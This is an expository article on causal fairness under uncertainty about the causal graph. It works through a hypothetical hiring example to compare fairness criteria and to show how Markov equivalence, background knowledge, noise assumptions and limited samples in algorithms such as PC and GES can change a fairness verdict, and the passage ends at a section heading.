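# Causal Fairness When the Causal Graph Is Uncertain

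## Causal graphs and the fairness definitions that use them

Causal fairness is an approach to judging automated decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or parole, by whether a sensitive attribute causes them. A sensitive attribute is a feature, such as sex or race, that should not put people at a disadvantage. An analyst draws a causal graph, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and uses it to work out what would happen if the attribute changed. Most methods assume the graph is correct, but analysts rarely have a correct graph, and a different one can change the verdict from "fair" to "unfair" on the same data.

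An imaginary construction company scores job applicants. For each applicant it records sex (A, with 1 for a woman and 0 for a man), years of vocational education (E) and the result of a physical strength test (S). A formula fitted to its managers' past choices turns these into a score, Ŷ = S + 5E − 3A, and the applicants with the highest scores get the jobs. The −3 comes from the managers' habit of marking women down. *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the core of this example, in which gender affects hiring through strength.

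Suppose that men score 77 on average and women 55. The simplest fairness criterion is demographic parity, which requires the same distribution of scores in both groups:

P(Ŷ = y | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = y | A = 1)

The company misses it by 22 points on average. A list of scores by sex is enough to calculate this, without a graph.

People still want the causal version because the 22 points could have arisen in several ways, some of which look worse than others. The standard example is graduate admission at Berkeley in 1973, which *Capuchin* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) describes. The university admitted 44.3% of the men who applied and 34.6% of the women. Within departments, women had a slight advantage, but they had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

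Discrimination law also uses causal concepts. In American disparate-treatment cases, the plaintiff has to show a causal connection between the decision and the sensitive attribute (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020, *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*). *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) quotes a 1996 ruling of the Seventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court, in which the judges asked whether the employer "would have taken the same action" towards someone of another race, age or sex if "everything else had been the same". Lawyers call this the but-for test. It is a counterfactual question, and demographic parity involves no counterfactuals. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022) matches the test to formal causal measures.

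### From a graph to a counterfactual

To give those words a meaning, an analyst needs a structural causal model, which is a causal graph plus an equation that produces each variable from its direct causes and some independent noise. For the applicants, let the equations be:

E = 3 − A + U

S = 50 − 10A + 4E + V

Women have one year less vocational education on average, because schools steer girls away from the building trades. Each year of education adds 4 points of strength, because the courses involve heavy work. Sex itself makes a difference of 10 points in strength. U and V stand for everything else about a person, and each averages zero.

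A variable's parents are its direct causes, so A and E are the parents of S. Its descendants are the variables you can reach from it by following arrows forward, so E, S and Ŷ are descendants of A. Following the arrows never leads from a variable back to itself, so the graph is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG.

d-separation is the rule for determining what a DAG implies about the data. *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000), from Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, explains it in three steps. A path is any chain of edges between two variables, regardless of the arrows' directions. It is open unless it contains a collider, a variable where two arrows on the path meet head to head. Holding a non-collider on the path fixed closes the path. Holding a collider or one of its descendants fixed opens the path at that point. If no open path joins two variables, they are d-separated, and the graph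 implies that they are independent.

Education is a collider because the arrows from A and U both point to it. Sex and U are independent among all applicants, but among those with exactly three years of education, every man has U = 0 and every woman has U = 1, because the women needed a higher U to reach the same level of education as the men.

An intervention, written do(A = a), replaces the equation for A with the constant a and deletes the arrows into A. P(Ŷ | do(A = a)) is the distribution of scores if everyone had A = a, whereas P(Ŷ | A = a) is the distribution among people who actually have A = a. Nothing in the graph causes sex, so the two distributions are the same for the company, and the total causal effect of being a woman equals the raw gap of −22.

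Statistical and causal measures of fairness differ when something else causes both the sensitive attribute and the decision. In an example by Makhlouf and colleagues, a school system fires 5.8% of teachers who started the year with weak classes and 5.8% of those who started with strong ones, so demographic parity holds. But schools in rich neighbourhoods have more strong classes, and they fire a quarter of their teachers who started with weak ones. Averaging the firing rates over all neighbourhoods in their overall proportions gives the rates under an intervention, which are 13% for weak classes and 4.4% for strong ones. Neighbourhood is the adjustment set here, meaning the variable one must control for so that the association equals the causal effect. Confounding can also make a group appear disadvantaged when the causal effect favours it. In a hiring simulation by Binkyte and colleagues,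 the employer hires 28.9% of liberals and 37.3% of conservatives, yet being liberal raises the chance of a job by 2.7 percentage points. Poverty, which is more common among the simulated liberals, accounts for the gap.

A counterfactual concerns one person. For example, a woman with three years of education and a strength of 50 has a score of 50 + 15 − 3 = 62, and the counterfactual is the score she would have had as a man. Calculating it takes three steps.

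1. Abduction: infer her noise terms from what is on file. The equations give U = 1 and V = −2.
2. Action: replace her sex with A = 0.
3. Prediction: run the equations forward with the same noise. Education becomes 4, strength becomes 50 + 16 − 2 = 64, and the score becomes 84.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) turned this calculation into a criterion in *Counterfactual Fairness*. Write X for the attributes other than A, and Ŷ(a) for the prediction that the same person would get with A set to a. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every x, a, a′ and y,

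P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Both sides condition on the same file, so they describe the same person. The company's formula fails because one side is 62 and the other is 84.

The most useful consequence is that any function of the non-descendants of A is counterfactually fair. This holds because abduction fixes the noise, so when action changes A, only A's descendants can change. To apply this lemma, a designer needs to know only which variables are descendants of A, not the equations or the arrows among the other variables. This makes it the natural basis for choosing features when part of the graph is unknown.

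In the hiring case it leaves the company with nothing to predict from, because education and strength both descend from sex. Kusner and colleagues expect this to be common with demographic attributes, and they describe two stronger sets of assumptions. One can postulate a hidden variable, such as talent, that influences the recorded ones and is independent of A, or one can write down full equations and predict from the noise terms, here U and V. They tried both on records of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades. The typical error (root mean squared error) was 0.873 with all features and 0.894 without race and sex. It rose to 0.918 with the noise terms and 0.929 with a hidden variable for knowledge, a modest loss of accuracy. The fairness of those predictors follows only if the assumed model of how race and sex affect grades is right, and Kusner and colleagues concede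 that no data can establish the equations. Infinitely many sets of equations fit the same distribution, even if one could experiment on every variable.

A predictor built on U gives different scores to a woman and a man with identical education, because the company has to use the applicant's sex to recover U from education. Kusner and colleagues accept this. They consider it wrong to compare the two applicants by education alone, because the same education implies a different U for each. In their car insurance example, aggressive drivers like red cars, one racial group also likes red cars, and race has no bearing on accidents. Pricing by colour alone penalises that group. In a linear model, pricing by colour and race together is counterfactually fair, because the coefficient on race exactly cancels the part of colour that race explains. The example also shows that the lemma's condition is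 sufficient but not necessary, because a fair predictor can use colour even though it is a descendant of race.

### Interventional fairness and admissible attributes

Counterfactual fairness treats every influence of A as a wrong. A construction company will object that strength matters on a building site. Salimi and colleagues therefore let the user name admissible attributes, through which the sensitive attribute may legitimately influence the decision. With strength as the only one, a prediction is interventionally fair if, for every strength s and every y,

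P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a), do(S = s)) = P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a′), do(S = s))

Setting everyone's strength to s removes the arrows into S. That leaves the direct penalty of 3 points and the 5 points lost to the missing year of education, so the company's unfairness is 8 points.

Salimi and colleagues define a stricter version, "justifiable fairness", in which the equality must also hold when any further attributes are fixed. For example, if the company added 5 points for women instead of subtracting 3, the bonus would offset the missing year of education, and the formula would pass with only strength held fixed. It would fail with education also held fixed, because women would then score 5 points higher than men. Zuo and colleagues use "interventional fairness" for the version with one fixed admissible set, which is what the term means from here on.

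An auditor who wants to check the criterion can do without U, V and the equations. What the auditor does need is the right adjustment. With the graph as it stands, education is a cause of strength, and the formula is

P(Ŷ | do(A = a), do(S = s)) = Σₑ P(Ŷ | a, s, e) P(e | a)

If strength affected education, because strong teenagers get places on building courses more easily, setting someone's strength would change their education too. The last factor would then have to be P(e | a, s). Both versions are easy to estimate, but we need the graph to know which one is the causal effect.

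One way around this is to use a score that depends only on admissible attributes and non-descendants of A, which is interventionally fair, as Zuo and colleagues note. If the company used only admissible attributes, it could rank applicants by strength and would need no graph. But it would lose all the information that education provides about them, and in experiments by Salimi and colleagues, dropping even one inadmissible attribute could reduce accuracy.

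The two camps disagree about whether averages are enough to judge fairness. Kusner and colleagues object that equal distributions under do() are compatible with strong discrimination against half of the people and in favour of the other half. Salimi and colleagues agree, and give an example in which an unrecorded coin flip decides whether an applicant would be admitted only as a man or only as a woman. Everyone's outcome then depends on their sex, but the criterion detects no discrimination. They reply that data cannot reveal individual counterfactuals, so nobody can test a criterion that relies on them. Both objections are right, so choosing between the criteria means either relying on untestable equations or missing effects that cancel across people.

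### Path-specific fairness

Interventional fairness also cannot separate the fair and unfair parts of the strength gap, because holding strength fixed removes both. Part of the gap exists because women have had less education, and education builds strength. Someone who thinks that schools wronged these women will count that part as unfair and only the direct effect of sex on strength as fair.

Nabi and Shpitser draw it by defining discrimination as an effect along particular paths of the graph. Which paths count depends on the job. A fitness test may be appropriate for construction work and out of place in accounting. Suppose the company's critics treat as unfair the direct arrow from sex to the score and every path that starts with the arrow from sex to education. The relevant quantity is a nested counterfactual:

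Ŷ(a, E(a), S(a′, E(a)))

This is the score a person would get if their sex were a along the unfair paths and a′ along the fair one. The path-specific effect is the average of this score minus the average score when sex is a′ along every path. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) builds constraints on such effects for two mediators (variables that transmit the effect), one of which causes the other. Under the company's equations, the path-specific effect is −12: −3 from the direct arrow, −5 from education and −4 from education acting through strength.

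Interpreting the court's phrase "everything else had been the same" also involves a choice of paths. Nabi and Shpitser read it as changing the applicant's sex while keeping her job characteristics the same, which leaves only the direct arrow. On that reading, the company should add just 3 points to the score of the woman who got 62, compared with 22 under counterfactual fairness.

*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) applies the idea to individuals. The method recovers a person's noise terms, then reruns the equations with the sensitive attribute set to its baseline along the unfair arrows only. For this applicant, education rises to 4, strength to 50 − 10 + 16 − 2 = 54, and the score to 74. The remaining 10-point gap between her and her male counterpart is the direct effect of sex on strength. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) gives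 the procedure for any graph. It first computes all variables at one value of A, then recomputes them at the other, with each variable using new values from parents on the chosen paths and old values from the rest. Both passes use the structural equations, so the individual version requires more knowledge than any other definition here.

One can sometimes compute the average effect without equations, if one assumes that certain counterfactuals are independent of each other. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) shows when this is possible. A quantity is identifiable if it has a single value that one can compute from the available distributions and the graph. A path-specific effect is not identifiable if it reaches some variable along a chosen path and leaves that variable along both a chosen path and an excluded one. Under the critics' division the effect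 is identifiable, because everything that goes through education is unfair. If they had called education's influence on the score unfair but its influence through strength fair, education would be such a variable, and even perfect experiments on every attribute would not determine the effect.

All of this assumes that education causes strength, but data alone often can't determine the direction of such an edge, as Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022) stress in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*. The direction can change the conclusion. If U and V are normally distributed with standard deviations of 1 and 2, we can reverse the arrow and refit the equations so that they reproduce exactly the same distribution of applicants. In the refitted equations, women have 1.8 years more education than men of equal strength. The total effect of sex on the score is still −22, but the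 effect along the direct arrow and the arrow from sex to education changes from −12 to +6, so a formula that discriminated against women now appears to favour them.

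## What observational data can and cannot determine about a causal graph

If the construction company records only sex, education and strength, it cannot find out whether education builds strength or strength leads to education by looking at more applicants. To see why, suppose that the company has unlimited records, so it knows every probability exactly, and that no hidden variable influences two of the recorded ones.

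### Chains, forks and colliders

Consider only the male applicants, which takes sex out of the picture, and add a variable D, the distance from an applicant's home to the nearest vocational college. Suppose that there is an edge between distance and education and another between education and strength, but none between distance and strength. The arrows can point in four ways:

- D → E → S, a chain: boys who live far away get less training, and training builds strength.
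- D ← E ← S, also a chain: strong boys get more training, and trainees move closer to the college.
- D ← E → S, a fork: trainees move closer, and training builds strength.
- D → E ← S, a collider: distance and strength both affect how much training a boy gets.

Under either chain or the fork, distance and strength are related overall but independent among men with the same education, because holding education fixed closes the only path between them. Under the collider, they are independent overall but related among men with the same education.

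The chains and the fork are in fact interchangeable. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, show this with Bayes' rule:

P(d) P(e | d) P(s | e) = P(e) P(d | e) P(s | e) = P(s) P(e | s) P(d | e)

The left side is the chain that starts from distance, the middle is the fork, and the right side is the chain that starts from strength. Any distribution that fits one of them fits all three. So if distance and strength are related, the company can rule out the collider but cannot choose among the other three graphs, in one of which strength comes before education.

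### From independences to a CPDAG

Graphs that imply the same independences are Markov equivalent, and all the graphs equivalent to a given one form its Markov equivalence class. Verma and Pearl proved that two DAGs are equivalent exactly when they have the same skeleton and the same v-structures, which makes equivalence easy to check. The skeleton is the graph without its arrowheads. A v-structure is a collider whose two causes are not joined by an edge.

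The theorem works because both features affect which variables are independent in the data. Adjacent variables stay dependent whatever else is held fixed, whereas non-adjacent variables are independent when some set of other variables is held fixed. If a and c are both adjacent to b but not to each other, b is a collider between them exactly when b belongs to none of the sets that make a and c independent.

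Inferring the graph from data also requires faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data comes from the graph's structure and not from effects that happen to cancel. Suppose that women had 2.5 years more vocational education than men instead of one year less. Education would then add 10 points to their strength, and the direct effect of sex would subtract 10. Sex and strength would be independent, and inferring the graph from the independences would give A → E ← S, with the arrow between education and strength reversed. Verma and Pearl cite a result that exact cancellations have probability zero under reasonable assumptions. Near-cancellations are more common and cause problems in limited samples.

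A completed partially directed acyclic graph (CPDAG) represents a whole equivalence class as a single graph. It has the skeleton that all members share, and each edge is drawn as an arrow if it has the same direction in every member and as a plain line otherwise.

To show how independences lead to a CPDAG, we include the women again and add a fifth variable, H, the cost of housing near the applicant's home. The true arrows are A → E, A → S, D → E, E → S and H → D, but the company doesn't know this and has only the probabilities.

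It starts with the skeleton, drawing an edge between two variables unless conditioning on some set of other variables makes them independent. This leaves A–E, A–S, D–E, E–S and D–H. Distance and strength have no edge because they are independent when both sex and education are fixed. Fixing education alone is not enough, because education is a collider on the path from distance through education and sex to strength, and fixing a collider opens the path.

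The next step is to identify the v-structures. Sex and distance are independent without conditioning on any other variable, so education must be a collider between them, which gives A → E ← D. No other v-structure fits the independences.

For the remaining lines there are four orientation rules from Meek (1995), in *Causal inference and causal explanation with background knowledge*. Each of them picks a direction because the opposite one would create a cycle or a v-structure that the data exclude. In the form that *Active causal structure learning with advice* (2023) gives, with the letters changed, they are:

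- R1: if a → b — c, and a and c are not adjacent, then b → c.
- R2: if a → b → c and a — c, then a → c.
- R3: if a — c, and a is adjacent to b and d, which both have arrows into c and are not adjacent to each other, then a → c.
- R4: if a — c and d → b → c, where a is adjacent to b and d, and c and d are not adjacent, then a → c.

R1 applies to D → E — S and gives E → S. R2 then applies to A → E → S and gives A → S. The line between distance and housing cost stays undirected because neither direction creates a cycle or a new v-structure. The class therefore has two members. Meek proved that R1, R2 and R3 find every arrow the members share, and that R4 is needed only when someone adds outside knowledge.

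By recording another variable, the company has learned from observational data alone that education builds strength. The remaining uncertainty about housing costs does not affect which variables descend from sex. But the conclusion about education depends on distance having no direct effect on strength. If farm work makes rural applicants stronger, the graph gains an arrow from D to S, and the data no longer determine the direction between education and strength. In general, one can flip a single arrow and stay in the equivalence class exactly when its two ends have the same other parents. Here, education and strength would both have sex and distance as other parents, so the arrow between them could be flipped.

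### How many graphs remain

The number of members depends on the shape of the undirected part. He, Jia and Yu (2015), in *Counting and Exploring Sizes of Markov Equivalence Classes of Directed Acyclic Graphs*, show that in a connected CPDAG with only plain lines, each member has exactly one variable with no causes, and any variable can be the one. In a chain or a star, choosing this variable fixes everything else, because R1 forces the other arrows to point away from it. A chain or star of d variables therefore has d members. In a complete graph, where every pair is adjacent, there are no v-structures and any ordering of the variables gives a valid graph, so the class has d! members, or 3,628,800 for ten variables. Sex, education and strength form a complete graph, so six graphs fit the company's original data.

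On average, though, classes are small. Gillispie and Perlman (2001), in *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models*, counted every class for up to ten variables. With ten variables, about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ graphs fall into 1.1 × 10¹⁸ classes, an average of 3.7 graphs per class. Sonntag, Peña and Gómez-Olmedo, in *Approximate Counting of Graphical Models Via MCMC Revisited*, used simulation to reach 31 variables and found that most classes seem to be close to the average size. Schmid and Sly (2022), in *On the number and size of Markov equivalence classes*, proved that the expected class size of a uniformly random DAG stays below a fixed bound however many variables there are.

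The average class size of three or four graphs understates how many candidate graphs an auditor can expect, because it gives a class with one member the same weight as a class with a million. In Gillispie and Perlman's count, 27.5% of classes have a single member, but these classes contain only about 7% of graphs. The other 93% or so are each equivalent to at least one other graph.

The averages also come mostly from graphs that are far denser than that of a hiring process. He and colleagues found that most classes have an edge between about half of all pairs of variables. With 100 variables, that means around 2,500 edges, or 50 neighbours for each variable. Dense graphs contain many v-structures, which fix the direction of most arrows. Analysts usually expect real causal graphs to be sparse, and *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman, 2025)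 proves that for sparse random graphs the expected class size grows almost exponentially with the number of variables. Sparse graphs tend to contain many variables with only one cause, which itself has no cause. The arrow between the two can be flipped without leaving the class, and k such arrows that share no variables give at least 2ᵏ graphs. He and colleagues note that a class with 50 variables and 250 edges can have more than 10²⁴ members.

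Fairness depends on which edges are undecided, so even the exact size of the class reveals little about it. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) uses a star of 20 variables, which has 20 possible graphs. If the sensitive attribute is one of the outer variables, it influences nothing in 19 of the graphs and every other variable in the remaining one. Two possible graphs can be enough to cause harm. In the paper's example of a rejected mortgage applicant, the data cannot determine whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving, and the advice that takes the least effort under either graph leads to another rejection if the other is correct.

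*Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Counting and Sampling Markov Equivalent DAGs* (Wienöbst, Bannach and Liśkiewicz, 2020) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for counting the members of a Markov equivalence class. Earlier methods took exponential time in the worst case. The algorithm can also draw members uniformly at random, so an auditor can sample from a class that is too large to list. However, uniform sampling gives every member equal weight, and nothing in the data justifies treating the sample frequencies as probabilities about the true graph.

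### Background knowledge and MPDAGs

People usually have some causal knowledge that is not in the data. If they can use it to orient an undirected edge in the CPDAG, Meek's rules may orient further edges. The result is a maximally oriented partially directed acyclic graph (MPDAG), which represents the DAGs in the equivalence class that agree with the added knowledge.

An MPDAG needs more careful reading than a CPDAG. In *Interpreting and using CPDAGs with background knowledge*, Perković, Kalisch and Maathuis (2017) give an example with four variables, W, X, Y and Z. Every pair except W and Y is adjacent, and no edge is directed. The class has ten members. Learning that Z → X leaves five and orients no other edge. The path X — Y — Z still looks as if it could lead from X to Z, but with Z → X that would create a cycle, so X does not cause Z in any of the five graphs. If X were the sensitive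 attribute, someone who followed the undirected edges would wrongly list Z as a possible descendant. Adding background knowledge also makes it hard again to count the members of a class. Wienöbst and colleagues prove that no efficient method exists for MPDAGs in general, under standard assumptions about computation.

For fairness, the most useful fact is often that no other recorded variable causes the sensitive attribute. For example, an applicant's education cannot change the sex recorded at birth. In the company's three-variable graph, this fact orients A → E and A → S and cuts the six candidates to two, which differ only in whether education affects strength or strength affects education. Zuo and colleagues (2022) show that this knowledge alone lets a designer achieve counterfactual fairness as if the whole graph were known. The assumption is less safe for attributes such as religion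 or disability, which can have causes among the variables that an employer or lender records.

Later events cannot cause earlier ones, so analysts also sort variables into tiers by time and forbid arrows from later tiers to earlier ones. But the order in which variables are recorded can differ from the order in which things happened. The company tests strength after applicants finish their courses, but S → E is still possible because strength may have helped them get their places.

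Experts can also supply individual arrows. Meek's procedure accepts lists of required and forbidden edges and fails if they contradict arrows that the data have already fixed. If a manager claims that strength leads to education, the procedure rejects the claim in the five-variable example, where the data imply E → S. It accepts the same claim when the data include only sex, education and strength. The check is missing for undirected edges, where the expert is most needed, because an edge is undirected only when the data fit both directions. *Integrating Background Knowledge for Scalable Causal Discovery* (2026) is typical in assuming, for its theorems, that the supplied knowledge never contradicts the true graph.

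Language models have become a cheap substitute for experts, but their ability to identify causes is hard to measure because many test graphs are on the internet and may be in their training data. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) asked gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to write out several benchmark networks from memory. The model reproduced Asia, a well-known network about lung disease, almost perfectly, but it got two of 15 edges right for another network and none for a third. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) gave models part of a benchmark graph, asked for the rest, and concluded that the results call the current benchmarks into question.

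Memorisation can make a method look better than it is. *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* (2025) compared its own method with one that relies more heavily on what the model learned in training. The other method came closer to matching it on a standard benchmark than on a dataset whose graph the models had probably never seen. *DMCD* (2026), however, reports no evidence that memorised graphs explain its results, as the model could not identify the benchmark papers from descriptions of their variables. This evidence is limited, since a model could know a graph without recalling where it was published, but tests with altered descriptions support the same conclusion. Memorisation probably varies a lot between networks and models. Several of these tests used small models, so they are a poor guide to what the best current ones know.

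The more basic difficulty would remain even with a much better model. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) warns that models can invent plausible causal links, and builds on a framework in which a proposed edge is an assumption that is overridden when it conflicts with other constraints. This can catch an invented link between two variables that are independent in the data, but not a wrong direction on an undirected line, because that creates no conflict. A language model's arrow is no better supported there than the manager's, and an auditor should ask for a checkable reason for it.

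### Assumptions about the equations

Independence tests leave out much of the information in the data, such as the shape of the distributions. Combined with assumptions about the equations, this information sometimes identifies a single graph.

For the male applicants, the equations are again E = 3 + U and S = 50 + 4E + V. Suppose that U is −1 or 1 and V is −2 or 2, each with equal chance, so the noise is not normal. Men then have two or four years of education. Those with two have a strength of 56 or 60, and those with four have 64 or 68. If we fit a line that predicts strength from education, the errors are −2 or 2 at both levels of education, so they are independent of education, the supposed cause.

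Now fit the line the other way. The best linear prediction of education from strength is 3 + 0.2(S − 62), and its errors are as follows:

| Strength | Education | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 60 | 2 | 2.6 | −0.6 |
| 64 | 4 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| 68 | 4 | 4.2 | −0.2 |

The errors are three times as large in the middle as at the ends, so they depend on strength. If the true equation is linear with independent noise, strength cannot be the cause. Linear non-Gaussian methods extend this reasoning to whole graphs. It fails when the noise is normal, because the errors are then independent of the predictor whichever variable is treated as the cause. Additive-noise methods replace the straight line with a curve but still require additive noise that is independent of the causes. They can usually determine the direction, but not when the equation is linear and the noise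 is normal.

If the assumption of additive noise is false, these methods can lead to complete confidence in the wrong graph. Suppose that training raises a man's strength from 56 to 64 once he has done enough of it. A quarter of men have one year of training, half have three and a quarter have five. One year is never enough, three years are enough for half of the men who do them, and five years are always enough. Training affects strength, but the noise is not additive, because strength varies among men with three years of training and not among the others.

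The model does fit in the other direction, with strength as the cause. Men with a strength of 56 have one or three years of education in equal numbers, and men with 64 have three or five. So education equals S/4 − 12, plus or minus 1, and the error is independent of strength. Both kinds of method therefore give the wrong answer, that strength causes education. Fitting a curve instead of a line does not change this, because the spread of strength would still differ between men with one year of education and men with three. Adding more applicants would not correct the answer, but would make it look more certain.

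An analyst can sometimes detect a false assumption because the errors are not independent in either direction. But a good fit in one direction does not show that the assumption holds, as the threshold example demonstrates.

### Doubt that more data do not remove

Some uncertainty about a graph comes from having limited data. If the true graph for the male applicants is a chain, each new record tends to add evidence against the collider, and with enough records the company can rule it out. More data can also resolve any uncertainty about the skeleton or the v-structures, provided that faithfulness holds and there are no hidden common causes.

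More observational data, however, usually does not reduce doubt about which member of the class is true. Meek notes that the usual scores for comparing graphs, such as the Bayesian information criterion, are identical for equivalent graphs. If an analyst who has data only on sex, education and strength starts out 70% sure that education builds strength and 30% sure of the reverse, the usual Bayesian calculation still gives 70% and 30% after a million applicants. This is true whether the 70% came from a careful expert or a language model's guess.

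The same is true of any measure of unfairness that depends on the direction, such as the path-specific effect that was −12 with education first and +6 with strength first. Data on a million applicants would give a very narrow confidence interval around each number, but the two would still differ by 18 points. To choose between them, the company would have to record something new, such as the distance to the nearest college, or run an experiment, such as a lottery for places on building courses.

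## How limited samples lead to a wrong graph

With only a few hundred records, the construction company has to use statistical tests to decide which variables are independent, and some of its decisions will be wrong. Unlimited records would remove these errors. They are harder to notice than an undecided direction, because a CPDAG has an undirected line wherever the data fit both directions but does not mark where a test has wrongly deleted an edge.

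### The PC algorithm

The best-known method for learning a CPDAG from data is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It works like the five-variable example, but with tests in place of known probabilities. Colombo and Maathuis (2012), in *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning*, describe three steps:

1. Delete edges. Start with an edge between every pair of variables. Test each pair for independence, first on its own, then with one other variable held fixed, then with two, and so on. Hold fixed only variables that still share an edge with one of the pair. Delete the edge as soon as a test finds the pair independent, and record which variables were held fixed.
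2. Orient colliders, using the recorded sets.
3. Propagate directions. Apply Meek's rules R1 to R3 until they orient nothing more.

For the company, the first round deletes the edges linking sex to distance and housing cost. The second round holds distance fixed and deletes the edges linking housing cost to education and strength. The third round holds sex and education fixed and deletes the edge between distance and strength. If every test is right and faithfulness holds, PC returns the true CPDAG.

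### How one wrong test spreads

Step 1 saves a lot of time by holding only remaining neighbours fixed, but this makes later tests depend on earlier ones. Suppose women had 2.4 more years of vocational education than men, just under the 2.5 years at which the effect of sex through education would cancel its direct effect on strength. Both arrows out of sex represent large effects, but the total gap in strength is only 0.4 points. With equal numbers of men and women and the earlier noise levels (standard deviations of 1 for U and 2 for V), the correlation between sex and strength is about −0.04. With 500 records, a test at the 1% level fails to detect this correlation more than nine times out of ten, and PC then deletes the edge between sex and strength in the first round.

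Even if every other test is right, two more errors follow:

- To separate distance from strength, PC would have to hold sex and education fixed together. But sex is no longer a neighbour of either distance or strength, so PC never runs that test. Holding education alone fixed is not enough, so PC keeps a false edge between distance and strength.
- PC found sex and strength independent without holding education fixed, so, as with an exact cancellation, it draws A → E ← S and reverses the true arrow from education to strength.

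One wrong test has deleted an edge, added another and reversed a third. The result is still a valid CPDAG, so nothing about it looks wrong. In the new graph, strength is not a descendant of sex. If the company ranked applicants by strength and treated education as admissible, it would calculate an unfairness of zero, even though women are 10 points weaker than men with the same education.

The errors in the graph can also depend on the order of the columns in the data file. Colombo and Maathuis ran PC on the activity of 5,361 genes in 63 yeast organisms, using 25 random orderings of the genes. Each run found around 5,000 edges. About 1,500 of them appeared under every ordering, but about 2,000 appeared under half of the orderings or fewer. Hiring data rarely have so many more variables than records, and Colombo and Maathuis consider the problem minor when there are few variables.

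Sometimes the errors contradict each other. Two colliders may require opposite directions for the same edge, so at least one test must be wrong. The standard software, pcalg, kept whichever direction came last. According to *High dimensional sparse covariance estimation via directed acyclic graphs* (2009), PC can return a graph that represents no equivalence class.

Colombo and Maathuis propose several repairs. PC-stable updates the lists of neighbours only at the end of each round. A conservative version orients a triple only if the middle variable is in all of the sets that separate the outer two, or in none of them. Another version marks contradictory edges with two arrowheads. These repairs remove the dependence on column order and make some errors visible, but they do not restore a true edge that a test has deleted. They would not help with the near-cancellation, because the wrong deletion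 happens in the first round and the later tests give consistent results.

### How often a test misses an edge

PC keeps an edge only if there is enough evidence for it. For normally distributed variables, the evidence is the partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains between two variables when others are held fixed. Kalisch and Bühlmann (2008), in *Estimating high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with the PC-algorithm*, use Fisher's z test. It converts the sample partial correlation r into

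z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

and keeps the edge if √(n − k − 3) · |z| exceeds a threshold, where n is the number of records and k the number of variables held fixed. At a significance level of 0.01 the threshold is 2.576.

In the earlier example of a company where women have less education than men, suppose the gap is a fifth of a year and half of the applicants are women. Suppose also that education otherwise has a standard deviation of one year among people who live equally far from the college. The partial correlation between sex and education, holding distance fixed, is then about 0.1 in absolute value, which gives z = 0.1003.

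With 500 records, the test statistic averages √496 × 0.1003 = 2.23. It varies around that average with a standard deviation of about 1, so it exceeds 2.576 only 37% of the time. With 2,000 records it averages 4.48, and the test finds the edge 97% of the time. The probability of finding a real effect is called the power of the test. Halving the correlation roughly quadruples the number of records needed for the same power, so with a partial correlation of 0.05, the company would need about 2,000 records to reach 37%.

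A graph usually contains several weak edges. If there are ten like this one and the tests are independent, with 500 records you would find between three and four of them on average, and the chance of finding all ten is about 1 in 23,000. With 2,000 records, the chance of finding all ten is 75%. PC does worse than these figures because it deletes an edge that fails any one of the tests it runs on that edge.

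### Searching by score

Other methods score each graph and look for the one with the highest score. Greedy equivalence search (GES) starts without edges and moves from one equivalence class to another, first adding edges while the score improves and then removing them. Chickering (2002) proved in *Optimal Structure Identification With Greedy Search* that GES finds the right class in the limit of large samples. Best order score search (BOSS) instead looks for the best ordering of the variables and chooses each variable's parents from those that come before it.

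Both commonly use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which scores a graph by its fit minus ½ ln n for each parameter, where n is the number of records. The penalty is needed because adding an edge never worsens the fit. An added edge improves the fit by −(n/2) ln(1 − r²), where r is the sample partial correlation between the two variables given the parents already in the graph. The edge therefore raises the score only if r² is greater than about (ln n)/n. This requires a partial correlation of at least about 0.11 in absolute value with 500 records and 0.06 with 2,000.

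So the penalty works much like a significance test. At 500 records it is equivalent to testing at the 1.3% level, and at 2,000 records at the 0.6% level. Some users make it heavier. Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, ran BOSS with a penalty of 2, and resampling 800 records of just three variables still gave them two different CPDAGs. For a true partial correlation of 0.1, the chances of keeping the edge are:

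| Rule | 500 records | 2,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher z test at the 1% level | 37% | 97% |
| BIC | 40% | 96% |
| BIC with double the penalty | 10% | 72% |

A score-based method compares whole graphs, so it avoids PC's chain of tests, but a missing edge still affects the directions of the others. If either kind of method drops the edge between sex and education, the graph that best fits the remaining dependences has A → S ← E, which makes sex and education separate causes of strength.

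### Why no sample size is always enough

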